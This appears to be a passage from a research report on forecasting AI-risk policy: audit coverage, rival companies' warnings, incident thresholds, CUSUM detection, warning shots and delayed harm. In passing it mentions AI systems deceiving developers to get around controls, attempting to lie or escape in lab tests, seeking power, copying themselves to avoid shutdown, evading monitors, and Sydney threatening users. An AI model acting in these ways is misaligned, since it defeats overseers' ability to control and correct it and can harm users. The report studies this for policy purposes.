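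Developers could learn more about coverage by running new audits on old models. If last year's audit found misbehaviour in 2% of a model's tasks and this year's audit found it in 3% of the same tasks, last year's audit can't have caught more than two-thirds of it. EleutherAI found that Anthropic's published audit scores for a given model tend to get worse as the audits improve, which suggests that earlier audits missed problems. This method measures past coverage, so its results also arrive late. It also requires developers to keep old models and records of how people used them.

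The percentages depend on parameters that EleutherAI often had to choose by judgement, including how easily AI systems avoid monitors. The model also treats all current misbehaviour as the kind that AI systems pass on to their successors, which the group says is not true today. The point about coverage doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it follows from seeing only the product of two unknown quantities.

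### Warnings between competitors

Companies have their own reasons to publish or withhold warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, describes two competing AI companies. Each has a private warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each company gains if the other slows down, so a company that is shown a warning may suspect that it exaggerates the risk.

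This suspicion can make a warning much less persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger and that a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real. If the rival thinks the company is honest and would give a false alarm only 5% of the time, a warning raises the rival's estimate of the danger to 64%. If the rival thinks the company would exaggerate and issue a warning 40% of the time when there was no serious danger, a warning raises the estimate only to 18%.

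The paper finds that companies can get stuck in a "hysteresis trap". They set too high a threshold of risk for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, and then even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. Sharing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also backfire, because it makes rivals trust shared evidence less. Warnings are most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This is a problem for early warning, because the first company to find a danger may be the one whose evidence rivals are furthest from being able to verify.

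A warning can also do harm when rivals believe it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which everyone can verify the danger, but the warning also suggests that the company is ahead. A rival that thinks it is falling behind may speed up its own research. In the model, companies with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose from this.

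In Ding's numerical example, one company in five finds evidence of a hazard, and 70% of those companies are technically advanced. Only 18% of the advanced companies with evidence publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. Overall, 79% of the evidence never becomes public. Officials therefore learn very little from a company's silence, which lowers the chance that it has found a hazard only from 20% to about 16%.

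Paying companies to publish warnings produces more of them but can make an accident more likely. With a larger reward, Ding's advanced companies publish 33% of the time and the others 50%. But the rival now speeds up after every warning instead of after 61% of them, and an accident becomes more likely than if no company could issue warnings. Without a reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, because a company publishes only if the protection outweighs the risk from a faster rival. This might not hold if a warning mainly protected the company's own users while a faster rival endangered outsiders whose losses the company ignored.

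A confidential channel works better in the example. If companies can also report privately to the people who fix the vulnerabilities, about 32% of hazards reach those people instead of 21%, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. However, only 24% of hazards become public. A forecaster would need to give the public and the people who receive private reports different levels of perceived risk.

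Warnings fail in the ICML model because rivals doubt the danger, and in Ding's because rivals accept it and race anyway. A forecaster could represent the first problem as a lower gain on warnings from competitors. The second belongs partly in how the forecast models decision-makers' response, since a warning raises perceived risk and true risk together. Both models are theoretical, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. To find out how many warnings are missing, Ding proposes mandatory evaluation logs, which an oversight body would hold confidentially, for comparison with what companies publish.

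### How supervisors' priorities change what people report

Supervisors who receive more reports than they can handle have to choose which to read, and their choices can affect what people report next. The OECD's incident monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisor that has the resources for half of its incoming work. Each month it receives on average 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts.

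They compared four policies in 100 runs each: first come, first served; random selection; highest priority first; and a mix of priority and variety. The reports handled under highest priority first had, on average, roughly three times the potential damage of those handled under first come, first served. This is partly because the set-up assigns more potential damage to expert reports. Putting priority first also shifts attention from ordinary users to experts.

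Cebrian and colleagues then let people react to how supervisors treated their reports. If $I$ is a group's incentive to report, it changes each month according to

$$I_{t+1} = I_t\,[\,1+\gamma(\pi_t-\beta)\,]$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the group's reports that supervisors handle, $\beta$ is the share that the group expects them to handle, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly people react. The incentive can't fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5. Under policies that favour high-priority reports, experts' incentives rise over time, while those of ordinary users and public testers fall.

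If reporting changed in proportion to incentives, and each group reached its limit, the monthly total would fall from 42 reports to 26 without any change in the underlying problems. Experts' share would rise from 12% to 29%. An official who judged risk by the total would think AI had become safer, while one who judged it by expert reports would see a 50% increase and think AI had become more dangerous. A trigger based on incident counts would be open to the same error.

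This feedback might even help with catastrophic risk. In the simulation, only experts report problems related to long-term effects on society or to whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so rewarding experts makes those problems more visible. The drawback is losing warnings about problems that ordinary users notice first, and the simulation can't measure that loss because it assumes users never report these kinds of problems.

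Nobody has yet measured whether people stop reporting when supervisors ignore them. Cebrian and colleagues tested their policies on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and giving priority to the most harmful ones worked much as it had in the simulation. But those conversations were not reports that people had chosen to send, so the test couldn't show whether this feedback occurs.

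## When does a threshold on observed incidents trigger action?

A threshold on observed incidents triggers action late if people miss most incidents, and the exact date depends heavily on chance. An incident counts only if somebody notices it, traces it to AI and takes it seriously. Forecasters may still prefer this rule to a model in which perceived risk rises smoothly, because governments often leave a danger alone until something goes wrong and because the rule is easy to code.

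### Waiting for the third incident

Suppose serious incidents follow a Poisson process whose rate starts at $L$ a month and grows at rate $g$. People observe a share $p$ of them, and a response starts at the $k$-th observed incident. By month $t$, the expected number of observed incidents is

$$\frac{pL}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)$$

Setting this equal to $k$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gk}{pL}\right)$$

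In the invented example below, the incident rate starts at 0.05 a month, or one every 20 months, and the response starts at the third observed incident.

| Share observed | Trigger month if the rate doubles every 7 months | True rate by then | Trigger month if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.6 | 0.35 a month | 60 |
| Half | 25.8 | 0.64 a month | 120 |
| A quarter | 32.4 | 1.24 a month | 240 |

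Halving the share of incidents that people observe doubles the wait if the incident rate is constant, but adds only about one doubling time if the rate is growing. For people to see three incidents, six have to happen if they see half of them, and twelve if they see a quarter. The total number of incidents grows at roughly the same pace as the rate, so going from six to twelve takes about one doubling time, or 7 months.

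The true incident rate almost doubles during a 7-month delay. At the trigger, it equals $L + gk/p$, where $L$ is the starting rate, $g$ is the growth rate, $k$ is the number of observed incidents required, and $p$ is the share of incidents observed. Doubling $k$ therefore has the same effect as halving $p$. Waiting for six observed incidents instead of three moves the trigger from month 25.8 to month 32.4. Faster growth brings the trigger forward, but the true rate is higher when it comes. With a 4-month doubling time and half of incidents observed, the trigger comes at month 17.8, when the true rate is already 1.09 incidents a month.

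These are the dates at which the expected count reaches three, but the actual count could reach it much earlier or later. With half of incidents observed and 7-month doubling, there is a 58% chance that the third observed incident has happened by month 25.8. There is a 10% chance that it happens before month 17, and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened by month 31. A trigger at the first observed incident would usually come sooner, but its date would be even less predictable, with an 80% range from about month 4 to month 23. A simulation should therefore draw the incidents at random in each run. If it fixes the response at month 25.8, it leaves out the cases in which danger grows for 31 months with fewer than three observed incidents.

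A running total is also a flawed policy, because it eventually reaches three even if the danger never grows. Officials could instead count only incidents observed in the last 12 months. In the growing case, this delays the trigger by about 3 months, to month 28.7. In the constant case, the chance of observing three incidents in any given year would be only 0.4%.

### Telling a rise from a run of bad luck

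Officials who react to every cluster of incidents will raise false alarms, and officials who wait for certainty will be late. The *CUSUM test* (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, makes this trade explicit. It keeps a running score of the evidence that a rate has risen from an old level $\lambda_0$ to a new level $\lambda_1$. If $X_n$ incidents happen in month $n$, the score becomes

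$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + X_n \ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen height. Suppose officials are used to 0.5 incidents a month and want to know if the rate has risen to 1. Each incident then adds 0.69 to the score and each month subtracts 0.5, but the score never falls below zero. A long quiet period therefore can't build up credit that hides a later rise.

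According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), an alarm height of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees that false alarms come at least $\gamma$ months apart on average. The average delay in detecting a real rise is then roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\lambda_1\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)}$$

where the bottom line is the amount by which the score climbs in an average month after the rise. If officials tolerate one false alarm every 120 months, the alarm height is 4.79. A rise from 0.5 to 1 incident a month adds 0.19 to the score in an average month, so it takes about 25 months to detect. A rise to 1.5, with the test tuned to look for it, takes about 7.

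These first-order approximations are most accurate when false alarms are much rarer than one per decade. Still, 25 months is a long time to miss a doubling of the rate. Officials could cut the delay to about 16 months by accepting a false alarm every two years, while reducing false alarms to one per century would add 12 months. If officials know both rates, no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same average time between false alarms.

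Even if false alarms average one per 120 months, officials may also get one early. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm is approximately exponential, so the chance of one in the first year is about 10%.

Observing fewer incidents lengthens the delay in detecting a one-time rise more than it does under exponential growth. If people see half of all incidents, the test has to distinguish 0.25 observed incidents a month from 0.5, and the delay doubles to about 50 months. A law that improved reporting could also set off a false alarm by raising the observed rate.

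A rate that keeps growing is easier to detect than one that rises once and stops. If incidents began doubling every 7 months from 0.5 a month, a similarly rough calculation gives an alarm after about 15 months. That is sooner than after a single rise, but the danger would be much larger, because the rate would already be 4.4 times its old level.

### Counting incidents or waiting for a severe one

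The number of incidents depends on how broadly officials define one. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since its launch in November 2020. Under that definition, a threshold of three incidents would have triggered action years ago. Lawmakers have mostly chosen severity thresholds instead, so a single sufficiently bad event triggers action.

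The formula above also covers a trigger that requires a single severe incident. If a share $s$ of incidents is severe enough and nobody misses a severe one, the expected number of severe incidents reaches one when the total reaches $1/s$. The count trigger in the example requires six incidents in total, so the severity trigger comes later if fewer than one incident in six is severe. If one in twenty is severe, it comes at about month 37, with an 80% range from month 17 to month 46. A forecast that relies on a single shocking event therefore has a particularly uncertain response date.

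In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues examined the thresholds in two laws and tested their own framework on ten AI incidents. California's SB 53, which contains the reporting deadlines mentioned earlier, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Medicare breach fell far below both thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million scam among the harms AI has contributed to, but that is only about one fortieth of the $1 billion threshold.

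SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm to have happened before an incident counts. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may be the only one who knows about the theft, and may never see what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues found one SB 53 provision that doesn't require confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. They propose more such triggers, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. Their framework includes one for stolen weights, loss of the developer's control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A forecaster modelling a pre-harm trigger would use the rate of precursors to disasters instead of the rate of disasters, and the precursor rate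 should be higher.

Severity rules also miss harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A rule based on the number of images would have triggered within the hour at any sensible threshold, but a severity rule applied to each image separately might never have triggered. EU rules on computer failures in finance require firms to group incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues do the same.

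Grouping fails when the harm is continuous. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger that fires whenever such harm is present would always be on, and people would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. A CUSUM test is one way to do that.

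Their own framework escalated five of the ten incidents, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Although the framework has a criterion for near misses, it discarded an alleged plot to use ricin that they describe as a near miss. Ten cases are too few to give an error rate, but even a framework written with these gaps in mind discarded an event many officials would want to hear about.

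### A threshold taken from past behaviour

A forecaster can set a threshold using data on past decisions. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington in which states brought back social distancing mandates for six weeks once deaths reached 8 per million people a day. The IHME team chose this threshold because it was the 90th percentile of the daily death rates at which US states had first imposed mandates, so nine in ten of those mandates had started at a lower death rate.

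With the rule, the model projected a total of 511,000 US deaths by the end of February 2021. It projected 1,053,000 if states kept easing their mandates whatever happened. About 199,000 people had already died when the projection began, so the assumed response reduced the projected number of further deaths by 63%.

Even with the rule, projected deaths overshot the threshold. California's peaked at 17 per million a day, more than twice the trigger level. Deaths are a late signal because people infected before a mandate begins keep dying for weeks afterwards. The SEIRb model of Rahmandad and colleagues has no such rule, so people in it can react before deaths reach any official threshold.

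The 90th percentile was a judgement call. It assumes that states would tolerate more deaths before closing down again than most of them had the first time. AI forecasters can't use the same method yet, because no government has repeatedly imposed and lifted limits on AI development at known levels of danger. But they can still ask when governments have acted in the past, rather than when a sensible government would act.

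### Do incidents change minds?

Unlike deaths in an epidemic model, AI incidents need interpretation, and an incident changes policy only if several conditions hold. It must happen while action can still help. People must feel its effects suddenly enough that they don't get used to them. It must also surprise them, because an event they fully expected gives them no reason to revise their beliefs. They must trace it to AI and conclude that developers should slow down, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

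Many of the disasters imagined as warning shots would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. An engineered pandemic would be frightening, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped create a pathogen would be harder still. AI companies might also argue that the world now needs better AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid or pipeline would be easier to link to AI, but people are already used to cyberattacks, and the natural response is to buy AI defences. Military uses could have the opposite effect from a warning, since a general who sees how well an AI system works may want more of it.

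A model can represent this with one more parameter, the share $q$ of observed incidents that register as warnings, and $pq$ then replaces $p$ in the formula. If half of incidents are observed and one in five of those registers (an invented figure), the third warning comes at month 41 instead of month 26, when it would come if every observed incident registered. If action has to start by month 24 to help, the chance that the trigger comes in time falls from 45% to 1.4%.

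The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to the concept of a warning shot, arguing that it "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early sign of AI that its developers couldn't control. Others saw an easily fixed bug, and many found it funny. Gwern points out that a warning shot, by definition, does no great harm, so anyone can take the lack of harm as proof that the danger is exaggerated. A promise to worry once there is a warning shot is therefore nearly circular, because the person making it will only count an incident as a warning shot if it already worries them.

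Two people can agree on every fact of a near miss and still revise their estimates of AI risk in opposite directions. Suppose both start with a 10% belief that AI systems are seriously dangerous. One thinks the near miss is four times as likely if the systems are dangerous, and moves to 31%. The other thinks it shows that safeguards work, treats it as half as likely if the systems are dangerous, and moves to 5%. In the gamma-Poisson model, by contrast, every incident raises the estimate. Forecasters should therefore define incidents by observable facts and estimate separately how people will interpret them. Gwern's objection invalidates a forecast only if the forecaster lists "a warning shot occurs" as an event and assumes that the response follows from the definition.

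Repetition may also weaken later warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems first tried to lie or escape in contrived laboratory tests, the least worrying setting possible, and that people were unconcerned. They expect slightly more competent attempts to then seem like old news. If each incident alarmed people half as much as the one before, the total alarm would never reach twice that caused by the first. A government that acted only when the total reached three times that of the first incident would never act, however many incidents there were.

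Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a clear disaster would lead to the right response. They note that COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible. After the attacks of September 11, the US overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A small AI disaster could likewise produce a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one. On this view, the response to a shock depends mostly on who has a plan ready when it arrives. Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist at the data company ZoomInfo, made a milder version of the point at a conference covered in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026). He said the biggest event isn't always the one that leads to new regulation, because timing, public pressure,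 press coverage and the way shocks combine also matter.

These arguments show that $q$ is below 1, but not how far below. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025, before the incidents of 2026, some of which did draw quick official responses. Among AI companies, distrust between rivals could lower $q$ further.

### What forecasters expect a warning shot to do

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI experts who were already worried about extinction and *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. On average, the experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Each participant then estimated how likely particular warning shots were and how their answer would change if those events happened.

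| Event | Chance (experts) | Extinction risk multiplied by (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Extinction risk multiplied by (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 37% | 1.9 | 16% | 13.4 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 66% | 1.1 | 32% | 3.2 |
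| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 54% | 1.4 | 38% | 2.4 |

Only five experts and eight superforecasters answered each of these questions. The 13.4 multiplier comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven barely changed their estimates on average. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how informative the questions were. The table is better evidence of disagreement about what would count as a warning than of any particular multiplier.

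The multipliers also combine two effects. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimate, but it may lead governments to act, which lowers it. If the evidence alone would double an expert's estimate, a response that halved the risk would return it to its original value. All three multipliers for the experts are above 1, so they didn't expect the response to outweigh the evidence. But the type of event may matter. When the institute asked a similar group about escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage, the worried participants said these would lower their estimate, because society would respond.

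The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, such as METR finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the participants expected the answer to one of the best questions about such demonstrations to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030. Both groups also said that they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, so an incident that convinces a few respected sceptics could have a larger effect than its direct evidence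 justifies.

In a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, participants put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% otherwise. They therefore thought inaction was more likely even after a catastrophe, though only five or six people answered a typical question. The workshop's definition of a catastrophe is an example of Gwern's circle, because a disaster qualified only if it led a senior official of a major power to express concern in public. This excluded disasters that officials ignored, so the 30% probably overstates how often a disaster would lead to action.

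### Concern without a disaster

Governments may also act before any disaster happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The median chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of about one chance in six by 2031. Forecasters therefore seem to think a restriction could well come before a major disaster.

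Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Others replied that voluntary restraint by companies makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, but the order didn't count because the company had already released them.

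Some individual forecasters have also become more worried without a disaster. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters whom McCaslin and colleagues surveyed again roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Recent events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the increases.

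There are several reasons to expect concern to keep growing. Many people haven't thought much about AI risk, so anything that draws their attention to it can change their view, including a harmless demonstration or losing their job. Politicians can usually wait for a disaster before acting because its victims are other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill politicians too. Governments also understood the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. That precedent also weakens the case, though, because they first used the knowledge to build the bomb. Another objection is that most people's beliefs respond more to vivid events than to argument. This is supported by the eight weeks of debate that barely changed the sceptics' views.

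A forecaster can include both routes by adding a monthly chance of action that doesn't depend on incidents. If that chance is 2% (an invented figure), the probability that governments have acted by month 25.8 rises from 58% to 75%. This calculation treats the two routes as independent, but growing concern would probably also make people more likely to take an incident seriously, which would raise $q$ and make incidents trigger action sooner.

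## What does the absence of disaster show if harm comes late?

If harm comes late, a quiet period is good evidence that old decisions were safe but weak evidence about recent ones. Thieves who copied an AI model's weights last month might not use them in an attack for another year, and until then nothing would look wrong. Decision-makers who judge risk by the disasters they have seen may therefore feel safe just after taking a very dangerous step.

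### Disasters already under way

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, the economists Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people with a disease. If the stock passes a threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is and can't tell that the stock has crossed it until the catastrophe arrives. The Greenland ice sheet may work like this. It could have passed the point of no return in the 1970s or still be short of it, and nobody can tell because it melts so slowly.

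For AI, the stock might be the capability of the most advanced system in use. Each more capable system would then raise the stock to an untried level.

Liski and Salanié define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived yet. Suppose a single step had a chance $p$ of triggering one, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of $m$ months. After $t$ quiet months, the legacy is

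$$\pi(t) = \frac{p\,e^{-t/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-t/m}}$$

The numerator is the chance that a catastrophe is on its way but hasn't arrived, and the denominator is the total chance of seeing nothing so far. This is ordinary updating on a quiet period, except that it accounts for the delay. The table applies it to an invented 10% chance and includes a delay of exactly 12 months for comparison.

| Quiet months since the step | Exponential delay, average 12 months | Exponential delay, average 5 years | Delay of exactly 12 months |
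|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 24 | 1.5% | 6.9% | 0% |

If harm takes five years on average to appear, two years without a disaster remove less than a third of the original worry. The distribution of delays matters too. An exponential distribution makes the first month the most likely one for disaster, so even early quiet is informative. If every disaster took exactly a year to develop, six quiet months would provide no information.

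The risk left by earlier advances also affects how well a pause appears to work. With the 12-month exponential delay, the chance of disaster is about 0.8% in the month after the step, and still 0.3% a month after a year without disaster. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a pause immediately removes the danger of further advances in capability. But if harm comes late, earlier advances could still cause disasters during the pause, and officials could wrongly conclude that the pause had failed.

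### New steps replenish the danger

AI companies take one step after another. Suppose they take a new step every six months, each with a 10% chance of triggering a disaster if no earlier step has done so. The average delay is again 12 months. The legacy is 10% after the first step and falls to 6.3% before the second, which raises it to 15.7%. It then falls to 10.1% before the third step raises it to 19.1%.

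By the fifth step, at month 24, the legacy is 23%. If the companies had stopped after the first step, it would be 1.5%. In both cases the public record would be two years without a disaster, and the chance of that was 76% even if the companies kept going. A forecaster therefore needs to know when the steps happened as well as how long there has been no disaster.

If the steps continue, the legacy settles into a cycle between about 17% just before a step and 25% just after it. With steps every three months, it peaks at 45%. If steps come more often than about every five and a half weeks, the legacy climbs towards 100%, because each step adds more danger than the preceding quiet period removes. These figures treat every step as equally risky. Liski and Salanié assume that each step is at least as dangerous as the last, and any increase in danger would make the legacy higher.

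### Why the best policy can stop and later resume

A high legacy can justify either more caution or less. In the case where Liski and Salanié derive an exact stopping rule, the planner stops raising the stock when the gain from raising it a little further equals

$$\frac{a}{a+\rho}\left[(1-\pi)\,\lambda D + \pi D'\right]$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which triggered catastrophes arrive, and $\rho$ is the planner's discount rate. If no catastrophe has been triggered yet, one more unit of stock has a chance $\lambda$ of triggering damage $D$. If one has already been triggered, the extra unit instead increases the damage by $D'$.

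Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that $\lambda D$ is 2 and $D'$ is 6. The expected harm from an extra unit is then 2 if the legacy is zero and 4 if it is 50%. A planner who would gain 3 from the extra unit should hold off at a legacy of 50% and go ahead once it drops below 25%. With a 12-month average delay, that drop takes about 13 months without a disaster. This use of the formula is rough because the full solution also lets the planner reduce the stock in the meantime. In the paper's simulation of a pandemic, a planner who cares most about saving lives orders a complete lockdown, relaxes it as the legacy falls, and finally lets infections return to their starting level.

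If $D'$ is only 0.5, because cutting back would barely reduce the damage, the cost of an extra unit falls from 2 to 1.25 as the legacy rises from zero to 50%. The planner becomes fatalistic and takes more risks, to enjoy the benefits while they last. In the paper's climate example, if cutting emissions does little to limit the damage, the best policy above a critical legacy is to emit without limit, even though this makes catastrophe certain.

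Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden responded more leniently to COVID-19 than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. But this explanation works only in the fatalistic case, because if lockdowns could have greatly reduced the damage, the same belief should have made Sweden stricter.

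Extinction looks like a fatalistic case, because a lower level of AI capability wouldn't make it less severe. A government that believed an AI catastrophe was already under way would then have less reason to restrict AI, so higher perceived risk would lead to weaker restrictions. However, in the model, the planner can't cancel or postpone a catastrophe after triggering it. If researchers used a pause to find and fix a dangerous fault in an AI system, they would cancel or postpone the catastrophe, and caution would be worthwhile again.

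Delay also favours experimenting for a simpler reason, because discounting multiplies the weight of future damage by $a/(a+\rho)$. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a 12-month average delay reduces that weight by 5%, but a 20-year delay halves it. For harms that arrive within a year or two, this is a weak reason to take risks, unless decision-makers are very impatient. A leader who discounted the future at 30% a year would give damage with a five-year average delay 40% of its full weight.

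### Hidden tipping points

The absence of disaster can also make a decision-maker more careful. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a decision-maker whose every action adds to a stock that cannot shrink. Once the stock passes an unseen tipping point, the chance of catastrophe jumps from zero to a fixed rate and stays there.

Restraint can delay crossing the tipping point, but it achieves nothing once the point has been crossed. Each month without a disaster makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, which strengthens the case for restraint. Guillouet and Martimort call this the *pseudo-learning effect*, as opposed to true learning, in which the decision-maker would find out about the crossing as soon as it happened.

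In the numerical example, there is a 90% chance that the decision-maker had already passed the tipping point at the start. Someone who ignored the future would act at a level of 2. The uncertain decision-maker begins only slightly lower, at 1.85, whereas one who knew that the tipping point was still ahead would begin at 0.59. After about five periods without a catastrophe, the 90% chance has fallen to about 6%, and the uncertain decision-maker becomes the more cautious of the two.

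An opposite effect, negligible in this example, occurs as the stock nears the highest level at which the tipping point could lie. The decision-maker then becomes almost sure of having passed it and stops holding back.

A fall in perceived risk doesn't by itself determine what a sensible government would do. In Liski and Salanié's model, when cutting back limits the damage, the best policy is to relax after a quiet spell, as a forecaster might expect governments to do. Guillouet and Martimort leave out the option of limiting damage by cutting back, and their decision-maker can respond to the same quiet spell by tightening up. Real governments may follow neither policy.

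### Learning in a laboratory or by use

Society can also learn about AI's harms while deciding how widely to use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a technology such as generative AI one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that use it won't be able to switch back.

In their illustration, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The formula for the legacy also applies here, so 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to 8.4%, and 40 years lower it to 3.3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence in its safety grows, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

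When a disaster would do more damage than the new technology produces, faster technological growth makes it best to adopt the technology more slowly. If the technology raises annual growth to 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption under the best plan takes almost 60 years. A more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of its benefits in the far future, so waiting sacrifices relatively little. When a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their parameter values are hugely uncertain.

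A model can assume that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, whether or not anybody uses it. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through real use. For example, a laboratory can't show how students' habits will change over several years once they have AI.

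The difference can reverse the advice. The next table uses Gans's two-period model with invented numbers to show what share of possible AI use a planner should allow in the first period. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A laboratory would detect a real harm half the time, while full use would always reveal it.

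| Chance that AI is harmful | Source of evidence | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | laboratory | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | real use | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | none | 0% | 0% |
| 28% | laboratory | 0% | 0% |
| 28% | real use | 100% | 42% |

At 28%, AI's expected benefits alone don't justify using it. If its use is reversible, a planner should still allow it everywhere for one period, because that reveals whether it is harmful. If its use is irreversible, the planner should allow only limited use. A planner who can learn from a laboratory should wait.

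Late harm weakens the case for learning by doing, because trying something out is informative only if the results arrive before the next decision. If harms took five years on average to appear and the planner reviewed the evidence after one year, only 18% of real harms would have appeared by then. In the reversible 28% case, full use in the first period still has an expected loss of 0.12, but the expected later benefit drops from 0.65 to 0.03, so the planner should no longer allow AI at all.

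The two papers also concern somewhat different dangers. Gans concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from, unlike a harm that destroys it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile. Because a regulator may not know which kind of learning applies, Gans cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a speed limit that adapts to new evidence.

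### The anthropic shadow

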